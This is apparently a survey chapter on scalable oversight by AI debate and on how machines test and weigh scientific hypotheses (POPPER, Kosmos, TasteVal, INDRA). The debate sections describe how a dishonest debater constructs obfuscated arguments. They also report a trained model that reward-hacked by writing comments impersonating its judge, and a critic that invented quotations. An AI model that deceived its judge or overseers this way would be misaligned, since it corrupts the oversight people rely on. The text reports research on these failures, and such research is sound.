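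*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) counts how many places in the transcript the judge has to inspect. For essentially every problem that debate can settle, that number needs to grow only with the logarithm of the problem's size, so doubling the size adds a fixed number of places.

Irving and his colleagues tested a toy version with handwritten digits, in which the judge was a program that saw only a few pixels of each image. With six pixels, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters competed to convince it.

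### Flaws that no debater can locate

The PSPACE result assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always tell which half of Alice's count is wrong. With limited computing power, Bob may know that her total is wrong without knowing where the mistake is.

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics questions in front of human judges. They devised rules against several kinds of cheating, such as evading questions and changing the meaning of an ambiguous statement halfway through. But they also encountered what they called obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong but neither can find the faulty step, and they had no rule against these.

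They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two unknown primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but finding its factors is far harder. A dishonest debater who denies that it has any prime factors picks a number X and argues that there are none below X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but if she could reliably say which, she could factor the number by repeatedly narrowing the range.

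A judge would probably see through this example, but the physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones. Barnes and Christiano describe how to construct them. The dishonest debater asserts a relevant subclaim that is probably true if his answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if his answer is wrong. He repeats this many times. If his answer is wrong, he ends up with several false assumptions to build on, but neither he nor his opponent knows which ones are false. An honest argument can be just as long, and the honest debater can't vouch for every step of it either. In both cases, almost any step the judge examines turns out to be true.

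Random questions expose a dishonest prover in sum-check because the algebra makes a false claim produce errors at nearly all the points the verifier might choose. An argument in English has no such structure. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only when an argument is short enough for the debaters to search thoroughly, or robust enough to hold despite a few mistakes.

Writing out every argument in full would avoid the problem but may be impossible. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version of a computation that people can judge may be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own version is short.

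### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) responds by changing Bob's job from finding the flaw to estimating probabilities. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into a few subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, assigns each a probability. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She splits that subclaim in turn, and they continue until they reach a subclaim simple enough for a person to judge. Alice scores points when Bob's probabilities turn out to be wrong in the direction she named.

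Suppose Alice has split a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true but says that one must be false, so the overall claim fails. To score well, Alice has to find a subclaim for which Bob's 90% estimate is badly wrong. If she picks at random, she will probably get a true one, for which Bob is off by only ten percentage points. If she obfuscates again in the next round, his error shrinks to about one point. An argument too complex for Bob to search now gives Alice no advantage unless she can search it herself.

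The main theorem has two parts. First, an honest Alice who can answer all her own subclaims, and whose argument is stable, can win against any Bob. Second, for every strategy Alice might use, some Bob can limit her average reward for wrong answers without needing vastly more computing power than she has.

An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims barely change its conclusion. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so the conclusion is fairly stable. A mathematical proof in which every step is essential is as unstable as an argument can be, and the protocol would save little work in checking one. Bob can also defeat a true argument if it is unstable. Brown-Cohen and his colleagues accept this because it makes the protocol err on the side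 of rejecting claims.

The protocol takes a lot of computation when Alice splits her claim into many parts. The bound on Bob's work includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is about a billion when q is ten. The theorem was wrong in an earlier preprint because of a mistake in the definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error, fixed it and became co-authors.

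### Experiments with human judges

Theory can't show whether actual judges do better after hearing a debate, and early experiments had conflicting results. In 2022, short debates did not make judges more accurate on questions about a long text. In 2023 and 2024, debate did help when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. When researchers at Google DeepMind let the judge see everything the debaters could in 2024, the benefit was small or absent. Some of the earlier gains had probably come from debaters showing judges evidence they lacked, rather than from judges weighing arguments better.

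*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study with 507 people. The researchers wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words. Each participant chose a statement before and after the session. About half started with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

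The share of people who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. Among participants who instead had a session with a single AI consultant arguing for one of the statements, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance. The debate group started ten points lower, so comparing the two groups' gains favors debate. Their final scores differ by only about nine points, and 57.6% is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

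Combining several people's judgments helped more. When Carro and colleagues weighted people's post-debate votes by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. People who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone.

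### Experiments with AI judges

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to AI judges, with these results:

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual people | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| Groups of people, weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
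| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

The models already knew most of the answers, so comparing them with people is unfair. To correct for this, Carro and colleagues instructed the models to hold true or false beliefs about each topic, which lowered their starting accuracy to about 50%. Debate then significantly improved the accuracy of GPT-4o (from 53.8% to 60.9%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 50.3% to 60.1%), but not that of three other models. These results are mixed, so the paper's title overstates them.

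Panels of seven AI judges did no better than panels of three. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels of seven judges drawn from different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation of when debate works. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles with answers a computer could check. A strong model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this with letting the proposer argue its case without a critic, and scored the judges on how well they recognised both correct and incorrect solutions.

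The critic raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of models, though in one of these the gain was only 7 points with a simpler prompt. In the other two pairings, the changes were +1.4 and −0.2 points, neither significant. Most of the benefit came from judges endorsing fewer wrong solutions. In the three successful pairings, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated its criticisms as claims to check. Where the critic failed to help, it was no better than the judge at this task, and the judge mostly summarised the critique. With only five pairings, this pattern is plausible but not established. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a single critique gave nearly all the benefit with less computation.

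Very weak judges may do better with a cooperative format than with debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI consultants work through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to defeat each other. This format beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judge but did worse than debate for two stronger ones, by 3.7% and 2.8%. The comparison covers only one pair of consultants, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

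### Training by debate

In all these experiments, the debaters had already been trained. Irving and his colleagues had proposed debate as a way to train models. Training puts more pressure on the judge, because a model rewarded for convincing a judge may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. They knew the right answers but kept them out of training so they could measure how often the judge was fooled.

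Without a critic, the model soon learned to fool the judge by inserting comments into its solutions that impersonated the judge. By 30% of the way through training, it did this about 90% of the time. Its rewards rose while its accuracy collapsed. In the debate version, the same model also learned to play a critic, which earned whatever share of the judge's votes the solver lost. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy held up.

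Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The two-point gain is small. The stability matters more, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

The result depended on keeping the critic's statements short. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote increasingly long objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think that training by debate will lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. Their limits of up to 150 words prevented it, but also left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. When they weakened the judge further, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. Allowing the solver a rebuttal partly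 made up for the weaker judge, although it had made no difference with the standard one.

In another test, they used the correct answers to train the critic. It learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when that was its task, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for persuading the judge to reach the right verdict.

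## How do machines test hypotheses about the world?

In most of the debate experiments, somebody already knew the right answers. But nobody can look up or prove from axioms whether an untried drug will help against a disease, so testing a hypothesis like that takes evidence. A machine can find the evidence in published papers or existing data, or produce it by running new experiments.

### Combining published findings

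In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease, in which the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes narrow too much in the cold. He had done no experiments, but he had noticed that papers about Raynaud's reported unusually thick blood and sticky platelets, the cell fragments that start clots. Other papers reported that fish oil makes blood thinner and platelets less sticky. The two groups of papers hardly ever cited each other, and Swanson found nobody who had connected them. In a trial with 32 patients, published in 1989, fish oil delayed attacks in the cold for people whose Raynaud's wasn't caused by another disease, but not for the rest.

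Swanson made this find largely by reading, then worked with Neil Smalheiser on software to do the searching. A program starts with the disease, C, and lists terms, the Bs, that turn up unusually often in papers about it, such as "blood viscosity". For each B, it looks for substances, the As, that other papers connect with that B. It drops every A that already appears in papers about C and ranks the rest, for instance by how many Bs connect them to C. In 1988 Swanson connected magnesium to migraine through eleven such links.

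The reasoning isn't logically valid, because fish oil could thin the blood without affecting whatever narrows the vessels, or its effect could be too small to matter. A program that only counts words can't distinguish a substance that thins the blood from one that thickens it, and a very common B, such as "inflammation", connects almost everything with everything. So the method produces hypotheses worth testing, and the evidence that fish oil helps came from the trial.

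### Knowledge graphs

A knowledge graph stores findings as labelled links between things, such as "drug X inhibits protein Y" or "protein Y is overactive in disease Z". Because the labels show the direction of each effect, a program can look for a drug that lowers what the disease raises. It can also follow longer chains than Swanson's and weigh many of them together.

In 2017, Daniel Himmelstein and colleagues published Hetionet, a network of about 47,000 nodes (such as genes, drugs and diseases) joined by 2.25 million links of 24 kinds. They used known treatments to learn which kinds of chains of links tend to connect a drug with a disease it treats, then scored 209,168 drug-disease pairs. A person can read any single chain, but nobody could weigh all the chains behind those scores.

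In early 2020, the company BenevolentAI searched its knowledge graph for approved drugs that might work against the new coronavirus, and picked baricitinib, an arthritis drug. The search suggested that the drug, besides calming inflammation, might block a protein that helps viruses enter cells. In the British RECOVERY trial, with more than 8,000 hospital patients, 12% of those who received baricitinib died within 28 days, compared with 14% of the others. The trial shows that the drug helps, but not which mechanism was responsible.

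Knowledge graphs built from papers are biased toward what researchers chose to study. Heavily studied genes have more links, so they tend to rank higher, and a missing link may only mean that nobody has looked for one.

### Adam, a robot that ran its own experiments

In 2009 Ross King, then at Aberystwyth University, and his colleagues described Adam, a robot that proposed hypotheses about baker's yeast and tested them in the laboratory. They had given it a model of yeast metabolism, written as logical statements about the reactions that turn one chemical into another, the enzyme that makes each reaction happen, and the gene that carries the instructions for that enzyme.

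The model had gaps where a reaction evidently happened in yeast but nobody knew which gene was responsible for the enzyme that catalyzes it. For each gap, Adam looked up genes for the same enzyme in other species and searched the yeast genome for similar DNA. Every match gave a hypothesis of the form "gene G makes enzyme E".

Adam then worked out that, if the hypothesis was right, yeast without gene G would have trouble with that reaction, so adding certain chemicals should affect its growth differently from that of normal yeast. The robot took a strain lacking the gene from a freezer, grew it and normal yeast with and without the chemicals, and measured how fast each culture grew. It could start more than a thousand experiments a day.

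Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes, and its data supported 12. King's group confirmed some of these by hand. They also found that earlier papers contained good evidence for six of Adam's hypotheses, and that this evidence was missing from its database. Those six were not new, but they served as an unplanned check on the method.

A 2004 prototype showed how a machine can choose among experiments. It gave each hypothesis a probability and each experiment a price, then picked the experiment likely to eliminate the wrong hypotheses most cheaply. For example, if eight genes are equally likely candidates, an experiment that rules out four of them whichever way it turns out is more useful than one that tests a single gene. The prototype did about as well as people on the same task and spent about a third as much as a strategy of always running the cheapest experiment.

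People could follow everything Adam did, because its hypotheses and deductions were short logical statements. But it could test only hypotheses that fitted its model, and most of science has no such model.

### POPPER

Language models can propose huge numbers of hypotheses about almost anything, in ordinary sentences. In *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025) say this creates a bottleneck, because experts still check most hypotheses slowly and by hand. Theorem provers can help in a few areas. For example, a system called AI-Descartes finds equations that fit the data and then tries to derive them from known theory, but Cornelio and colleagues note that this works only for certain problems in the physical sciences.

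*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents POPPER, a system that tests hypotheses written in ordinary language. One example is "Gene ZAP70 regulates the production of Interleukin-2". Interleukin-2 is a protein that immune cells use as a signal. POPPER tests for several different things we would expect to see if the hypothesis were true.

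One language-model agent designs a test and another runs it. The design agent is given the hypothesis and a description of the available data tables, but not the data itself. It proposes a test and states the test's null hypothesis, the claim that there is no effect. Another language model scores the test's relevance and discards the test if the score is too low. Otherwise, the execution agent writes and runs code for the test and reports a p-value.

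A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. For the 60 heads in 100 tosses described earlier, it is about 0.03. In one POPPER run, the agent tested whether the DNA around a gene called MAK16 had an unusual number of known links to immune traits. It picked 500 random stretches of DNA of the same length, counted the links in each, and estimated from these counts how often chance alone would give as many as MAK16 had.

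Stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 would risk too many false positives. If there is no effect, each independent test has a 5% chance of producing such a p-value, so the chance of getting at least one in 14 tests is more than half. POPPER instead converts each p-value into an e-value, a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if there is no effect. The published runs use e = 0.5/√p, which averages exactly 1 when all p-values between 0 and 1 are equally likely. POPPER multiplies the e-values together and stops when the product reaches 1/α, where α is the type I error rate the user will tolerate, or the chance of declaring an effect real when there is none.

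With α = 0.05, the threshold is 20. If there is no effect, the total also averages at most 1, so it can't reach 20 more than 5% of the time, because those cases alone would push the average above 1. Similarly, a gambler who starts with £1 and keeps staking all her money on fair bets has at most a one in 20 chance of ever holding £20, however long she plays. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, use the same mathematics to detect when an AI agent is heading for a wrong answer. They point out that e-values are particularly useful when the number of tests isn't known beforehand.

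For ZAP70, the calculation went like this:

| Round | Question | p-value | e-value | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does ZAP70's protein bind to proteins in the IL-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Do ZAP70 and IL-2 pathway genes tend to be active in the same tissues? | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
| 3 | Do DNA variants that change ZAP70's activity also affect the IL-2 pathway? | none (test failed) | 0.5 | 1.33 |
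| 4 | Do rare variants that alter ZAP70's protein go with immune traits related to IL-2? | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.78 |

Huang and colleagues leave the third row blank, but their final total can be reproduced only by counting the failed test as p = 1, which halves the total. In another run, the agent explicitly entered p = 1 for a test it thought it couldn't do. Their written algorithm instead leaves out failed tests, which would have given a total of about 61. Both totals are above 20, so the hypothesis passes either way.

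The freedom to keep testing makes each p-value count for less. Any p-value above 0.25 lowers the total, and one test would need a p-value of about 0.0006 to reach 20 by itself. A total of 30 doesn't mean that the odds are 30 to 1 in favour of the hypothesis, because the odds also depend on how likely the hypothesis was to begin with.

The system is named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who thought scientists should try to refute their hypotheses. The system tries to refute the null hypothesis instead, so a run can support the claim about ZAP70 but can't refute it. Yet if the tests fail to reject the null hypothesis, the agent that writes the summary is instructed to report the main hypothesis as false, even if its own assessment differs. That result means only that the hypothesis hasn't been shown to be true.

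### When POPPER's guarantee can fail

The limit on errors is a theorem, but it depends on three assumptions about how the agents behave.

The theorem assumes that if the main hypothesis is wrong, the effects that the individual tests look for are also absent. In biology, those effects are often present anyway. For example, two genes may be active in the same tissues because immune cells use both, even if neither regulates the other. A test would correctly detect the correlation, but POPPER would wrongly count it as evidence of regulation. The relevance check should catch such tests, but it is somewhat lenient. It rated about 85% of proposed tests as strongly relevant, whereas three members of Huang's team gave that rating to 77%.

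Each test must also add new evidence, meaning that its e-value still averages at most 1 given everything the agents have already seen. One of the published runs appears to break this rule. It tested whether the gene GRAP2 regulates IL-2, got p-values of 0.031, 0.18, 0.028 and 0.056, and reached a combined e-value of 20.9. All four tests used the same table of gene activity in different tissues. Three of them measured nearly the same correlation, once directly, once after adjusting for a third gene, and once in comparison with random genes, so a chance correlation would appear in all three. The first test alone gives an e-value of only 2.8. The conclusion was right, according to the reference data, but the evidence was much weaker than the combined e-value suggests.

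This assumption also requires the agents' training to be independent of the data. That is hard to guarantee with public datasets, because a language model may have been trained on papers about them.

Finally, the decision to stop may depend only on results already obtained. Someone who ran all the tests and then reported the highest total reached would break this rule. The 5% limit would still hold, since it covers the chance of the total ever reaching 20, but the reported total would exaggerate the evidence. Running the whole procedure several times and reporting only the run that passed would be worse, because the limit applies to each run separately.

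### POPPER's results

Huang and colleagues tried POPPER on hypotheses from several fields, including economics and sociology, and on hypotheses about genes. To measure errors, they shuffled the data so that there were no real effects to find. They set α at 0.1, which makes the threshold 10. The table shows how often each method declared an effect in the shuffled data, and its power, the share of real effects that it found:

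| Method | Errors, mixed fields | Errors, IL-2 | Power, mixed fields | Power, IL-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 63.8% | 58.0% |
| POPPER without the relevance check | 13.4% | 34.0% | 61.0% | 89.7% |
| POPPER with Fisher's older way of combining p-values | 31.1% | 26.4% | 74.1% | 80.0% |
| A coding agent without POPPER's procedure | 7.8% | 0% | 38.3% | 1.0% |

POPPER stayed close to the 10% limit and found far more real effects than the plain coding agent. This depended on the relevance check as well as the mathematics, since the error rate was much higher without the check. It also depended on the language model, which was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same procedure declared effects for 78% of the shuffled IL-2 hypotheses. Shuffling destroys many of the misleading correlations that real data contain, so POPPER may make more errors in ordinary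 use.

Nine computational biologists tested some of the same IL-2 hypotheses with the same data. Their error rate and power were similar to POPPER's, but POPPER was 9.7 times as fast and ran 2.5 times as many statistical tests. The comparison used only nine true and nine false hypotheses, so it could have missed a considerable difference in accuracy.

In 128 failed runs, the most common problem (36%) was that the agent misread a p-value or ignored its context. The second most common (28%) was weak tests that shed little light on the hypothesis. Only one case involved invented data or results. In one false finding, the design agent proposed a sensible test of whether DNA variants near the gene RAB39A affect immune traits related to IL-2. The execution agent got a tiny p-value, but it had instead tested whether variants affect the activity of RAB39A itself, in a type of white blood cell that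 may not even produce IL-2.

### The audit of Kosmos

POPPER needs somebody to supply a hypothesis, but newer systems attempt the whole process. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From AI for Science to Agentic Science*, sort scientific AI systems by independence, from tools that answer one kind of question to "autonomous scientific partners" that run the entire cycle of discovery. They say the most independent group that exists so far includes Coscientist, which planned and carried out a chemical reaction; the Virtual Lab, which designed nanobodies (small antibody fragments); and Robin, which proposed a new use for an existing drug. Robin fits this group less well, since people did its laboratory work.

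Such lists show what the systems produced, but not how often they are right. Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, checked three hypotheses about how cells or tumours respond to radiation. The hypotheses came from Kosmos, a system released in November 2025 that searches the literature, analyses data and writes reports. For each hypothesis, they compared the genes Kosmos had picked with thousands of random choices from the same data.

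The first hypothesis was that cells with more active DNA-repair genes before irradiation would respond more strongly through p53, a protein that reacts to DNA damage. In the data the relationship was weak and ran the other way, and 75.6% of random sets of five genes gave a correlation at least as strong. The data don't support the hypothesis, but Nusrat and Nusrat go too far in calling it refuted, because a test on only four types of cell could hardly have settled it. Four items can appear in 24 different orders, so even a perfect match, in either direction, would happen by chance two times in 24, or about 8%.

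Kosmos had also named two genes whose activity was supposed to predict how strongly 16 breast cancer cell lines would respond to radiation. One, OGT, did no better than chance, since 34% of random genes matched it. The other, CDO1, had a correlation of 0.70 with the response of one group of genes, and only 39 of 10,000 random genes did as well. The audit counts the CDO1 result as a well-supported discovery.

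The last hypothesis was that the activity of 12 genes predicts which prostate cancer patients will relapse after radiotherapy and hormone treatment. Given two patients, the 12-gene score identified the one who would relapse sooner about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Fewer than 2% of random 12-gene scores did better. But when measured by how much risk increased with the score, 37% of random scores did at least as well. Nusrat and Nusrat judged the hypothesis plausible but uncertain.

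Three hypotheses are too few to estimate how often Kosmos is right. But Kosmos presented the weak p53 relationship as an interesting discovery, and a simple comparison with random genes was enough to show that it was unremarkable.

### Why many tests produce false finds

Even the CDO1 result is less secure than it looks. If 39 in 10,000 random genes match CDO1, nearly 80 of the about 20,000 human genes should do so. Anyone who searched the whole genome for the best predictor would be sure to find a gene with an impressive correlation, and testing that gene on the same data would produce an impressive result again.

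The p-value of 0.0039 is valid only if somebody chose the gene without looking at these 16 cell lines. Kosmos had analysed the same data before it named CDO1, and the audit doesn't correct for the number of genes Kosmos may have compared. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that they reused Kosmos's data and that new data would be better. CDO1 is a promising lead that still needs to be tested on other cells.

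The same problem arises even when every hypothesis gets its own properly conducted test. Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, and a tester performs roughly as well as POPPER, confirming 60% of true hypotheses and 10% of false ones. It would confirm 60 true hypotheses and 90 false ones, so most of the hypotheses it confirmed would be false. If none of the 1,000 were true, it would still confirm about 100. Huang and colleagues warn of this problem and advise against treating everything POPPER validates as a true discovery.

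A strict remedy is to divide α by the number of hypotheses, which limits the chance of even one false positive. But with 1,000 hypotheses, this raises POPPER's threshold from 10 to 10,000, and few real effects would pass.

A milder remedy limits the average share of false finds among all finds. To keep that average at or below α when testing M hypotheses, one may accept k of them if each of those k has an e-value of at least M/(kα), provided the e-values are valid. For example, with a limit of 10%, accepting 50 out of 1,000 hypotheses requires all 50 to have e-values of at least 200. POPPER already produces the e-values this rule needs, but Huang's team left testing the rule for later work.

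Both remedies depend on a complete count of everything tried, including abandoned analyses. Human researchers often don't keep one. An AI system can log every analysis automatically, but it can also run thousands overnight and report only the best. People can avoid much of the problem by testing a hypothesis on data that wasn't used to come up with it.

### How well AI systems choose experiments

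A system that can't test everything has to choose its experiments well, as Adam's prototype did. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this skill on eight tasks in AI research, such as selecting training data or making a model resist harmful requests. They chose tasks that could be scored quickly and reliably, so their results may not carry over to biology, where an experiment can take months.

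The researchers wanted to measure how well a model chooses experiments, separately from how well it programs. The model under test only described experiments and interpreted the results, while a second model, always the same one, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one graphics processor. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same conditions without AI help in designing experiments, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. If that attempt took 40 hours to reach a certain score and a model took 20, the model's multiplier was 2.

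The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, beat the experts with a multiplier of 2.3, but the margin is uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Since December 2025 the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months, meaning that newer models reach a good result much sooner. The quality of their final results, regardless of how much computing they used, has doubled only every 14.6 months.

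The models were worse than the experts at telling real improvements from chance. Training the same AI model twice gives slightly different scores, because training involves random choices. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any single improvement smaller than it. Another leading model, Claude Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real. Someone who tries 30 variations and keeps the highest score is partly selecting for luck, which is the many-tests problem again. TasteVal guards against this by computing final scores on test data withheld from the model.

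More thinking between experiments may help. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep reasoning while it waited for results, it began writing down numerical predictions in advance and conditions for abandoning an experiment. Its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38, though the confidence interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes 1, which would mean no improvement.

An AI reviewer with access to the literature examined 540 of the models' submissions and found no entirely new components. Most of the successful submissions combined known techniques. The human submissions contained no inventions either, so the tasks may not have required any.

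In four of the tasks, the researchers also hid the scoring method, so models had to devise their own measure of progress. The multiplier of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop could be due to chance because there were so few tasks, and the experts Opus 5.0 was compared with could see their scores. But hidden scoring is closer to ordinary science, where biologists have no program that scores how close a hypothesis is to the truth.

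TasteVal also gives the model its problem, so it doesn't measure whether the model can pick one worth solving. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer to measuring that by asking models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, for 92 pairs. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, not far above the 50% it would get by guessing. Other human researchers agreed with them an estimated 77% of the time. These figures measure agreement with expert opinion, and some of the proposals the experts rejected might have worked.

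## How do machines put probabilities on hypotheses, and how accurate are they?

A procedure like POPPER limits how often its user reports an effect that isn't there, but it doesn't give the probability that a particular hypothesis is true. Someone choosing between ten promising drugs needs that probability, and so does a machine choosing which experiment to run next.

### Bayes's rule

The standard way to change a probability in the light of evidence goes back to Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century English minister. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, and the rule is

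odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × Bayes factor

The Bayes factor is how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose a gene has a 10% chance of being involved in a disease, and an experiment gives a result that is ten times as likely if the gene is involved as if it isn't. The odds rise from 1:9 to 10:9, which is a probability of 10/19, or about 53%. A second result of the same strength raises the odds to 100:9, a probability of about 92%. But the second factor has to take the first result into account. If the second experiment reused the same cells, it would probably have given the same result whether or not the gene was involved, so its factor would be close to 1.

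Alan Turing used Bayes factors to help break German naval codes, and measured them in decibans. A factor of 10 is 10 decibans, a factor of 100 is 20, and a factor of 2 is about 3. Pieces of evidence can then be combined by adding their decibans instead of multiplying their factors, which is convenient when there are many.

The arithmetic is easy, but the inputs are usually hard to get. The earlier example of the box of coins included them, but hypotheses about genes don't come with the inputs given.

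### Solomonoff induction and logical induction

In the early 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff found a way, in principle, to choose the hypotheses and their starting weights for any sequence of data. His hypotheses are all the computer programs that could produce such a sequence. Each program's starting weight halves with every extra bit of length, so a 10-bit program starts at 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program at about one in a million. The method discards programs whose output conflicts with the data, then predicts what comes next by averaging the predictions of the rest in proportion to their weights. After 010101010101, for example, the short program "keep repeating 01" easily outweighs the longer programs that print the same twelve digits and then do something else, so the method strongly favors 0 as the next digit.

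Solomonoff proved that if a computable process generates the data, even a partly random one, the method's predictions approach the correct probabilities. He also proved that its total expected error has a limit, which depends on the length of the shortest program describing the process. Nobody can carry out the method exactly, because that would require solving the halting problem, which no program can do. People can approximate the answer with short, fast programs, but they can't tell how close the approximation is.

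Mathematical hypotheses raise a different difficulty. Standard probability theory requires anyone who is certain of some axioms to be equally certain of everything that follows from them. An ideal reasoner would therefore have given the Riemann hypothesis a probability of 100% long before Alpöge and Claude proved it in November 2026. This doesn't help a mathematician decide whether to spend a year on a conjecture.

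In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues proposed a solution called logical induction. They imagined a market where a share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true, so the share's price works as a probability. The traders are all the programs that run reasonably fast. One might buy shares in a conjecture after it has passed a million numerical checks. Another might sell shares in two contradictory statements when their prices add up to more than $1. Each day the algorithm receives any new proofs and sets prices at which the traders, taken together, can expect to gain almost nothing. As a result, no fast trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

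If a fast program can generate a series of theorems, logical induction eventually prices each new one near $1 as soon as it comes up, even when the proof is far too long to have been found yet. For a digit of π too distant to calculate, the price of "this digit is a 7" settles near 10 cents unless some fast program can predict it better. Unlike Solomonoff's method, logical induction is computable, but it is much too slow to use. It also doesn't guarantee that the price of any single conjecture will be sensible by a given date.

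### INDRA's belief scores

Bachman, Gyori and Sorger (2023), in *Automated assembly of molecular mechanisms at scale*, describe INDRA, a practical system that collects statements such as "MEK phosphorylates ERK" (MEK attaches a phosphate group to ERK) from the biological literature. They ran six text-reading programs on 567,507 articles and abstracts, added the contents of existing databases, and merged duplicates to get about 900,000 distinct statements. The reading programs make many mistakes, so INDRA gives each statement a belief score.

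The score allows for two kinds of error. A random error affects one sentence, for instance when the program loses track of complicated grammar. A systematic error affects every sentence that mentions the claim, as when a program always confuses one gene's name with another's. If the random error rate is r, the systematic error rate is s, and n sentences support the statement, then

belief = 1 − [s + (1 − s) × rⁿ]

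The part in square brackets is the probability that the statement is wrong, either because of a systematic error or because the program misread all n sentences separately. One version of INDRA uses r = 0.3 and s = 0.05 for a reading program called Reach. A single sentence then gives a belief score of 1 − (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3), or about 67%. Two sentences give 86% and three give 92%, but the score stays below 95% however many sentences there are.

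When several programs find the same statement, INDRA multiplies their probabilities of being wrong. One sentence from Reach and one from Sparser, which has the same default error rates, give the statement a probability of 1 − 0.335 × 0.335, or 89%, of being correct. Two sentences from Reach alone give a slightly lower probability.

The ceiling turned out to be necessary. Sparser misread ten papers as saying that the protein MAOA binds MAOB, and the formula gives that statement a belief of 95%. The papers had reported a statistical association between the two, and Sparser took "association" to mean binding. Agreement between programs can also mislead, because the multiplication assumes that their mistakes are independent. Three programs read a sentence about *failing* to find that one protein phosphorylates another as evidence that it does. With Reach's error rates, three such readings would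 give a belief of 96%.

Bachman and colleagues checked 1,800 statements by hand to measure the error rates. A machine-learning model trained on these checks ranked statements better than the formula did, partly because it could use other clues, such as sentence length. Based on the model's scores, a curator who reviewed the roughly 2,200 most believable protein interactions missing from BioGRID, a standard database, should find about six in seven correct.

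"Correct" here means that the program extracted the paper's claim accurately. INDRA's belief score for a claim rises with each paper that repeats it, even if the claim later turns out to be false. The scores are therefore a sound basis for deciding which statements to look at, but they don't measure whether the papers themselves are right, which is usually the uncertainty scientists care about most.

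### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

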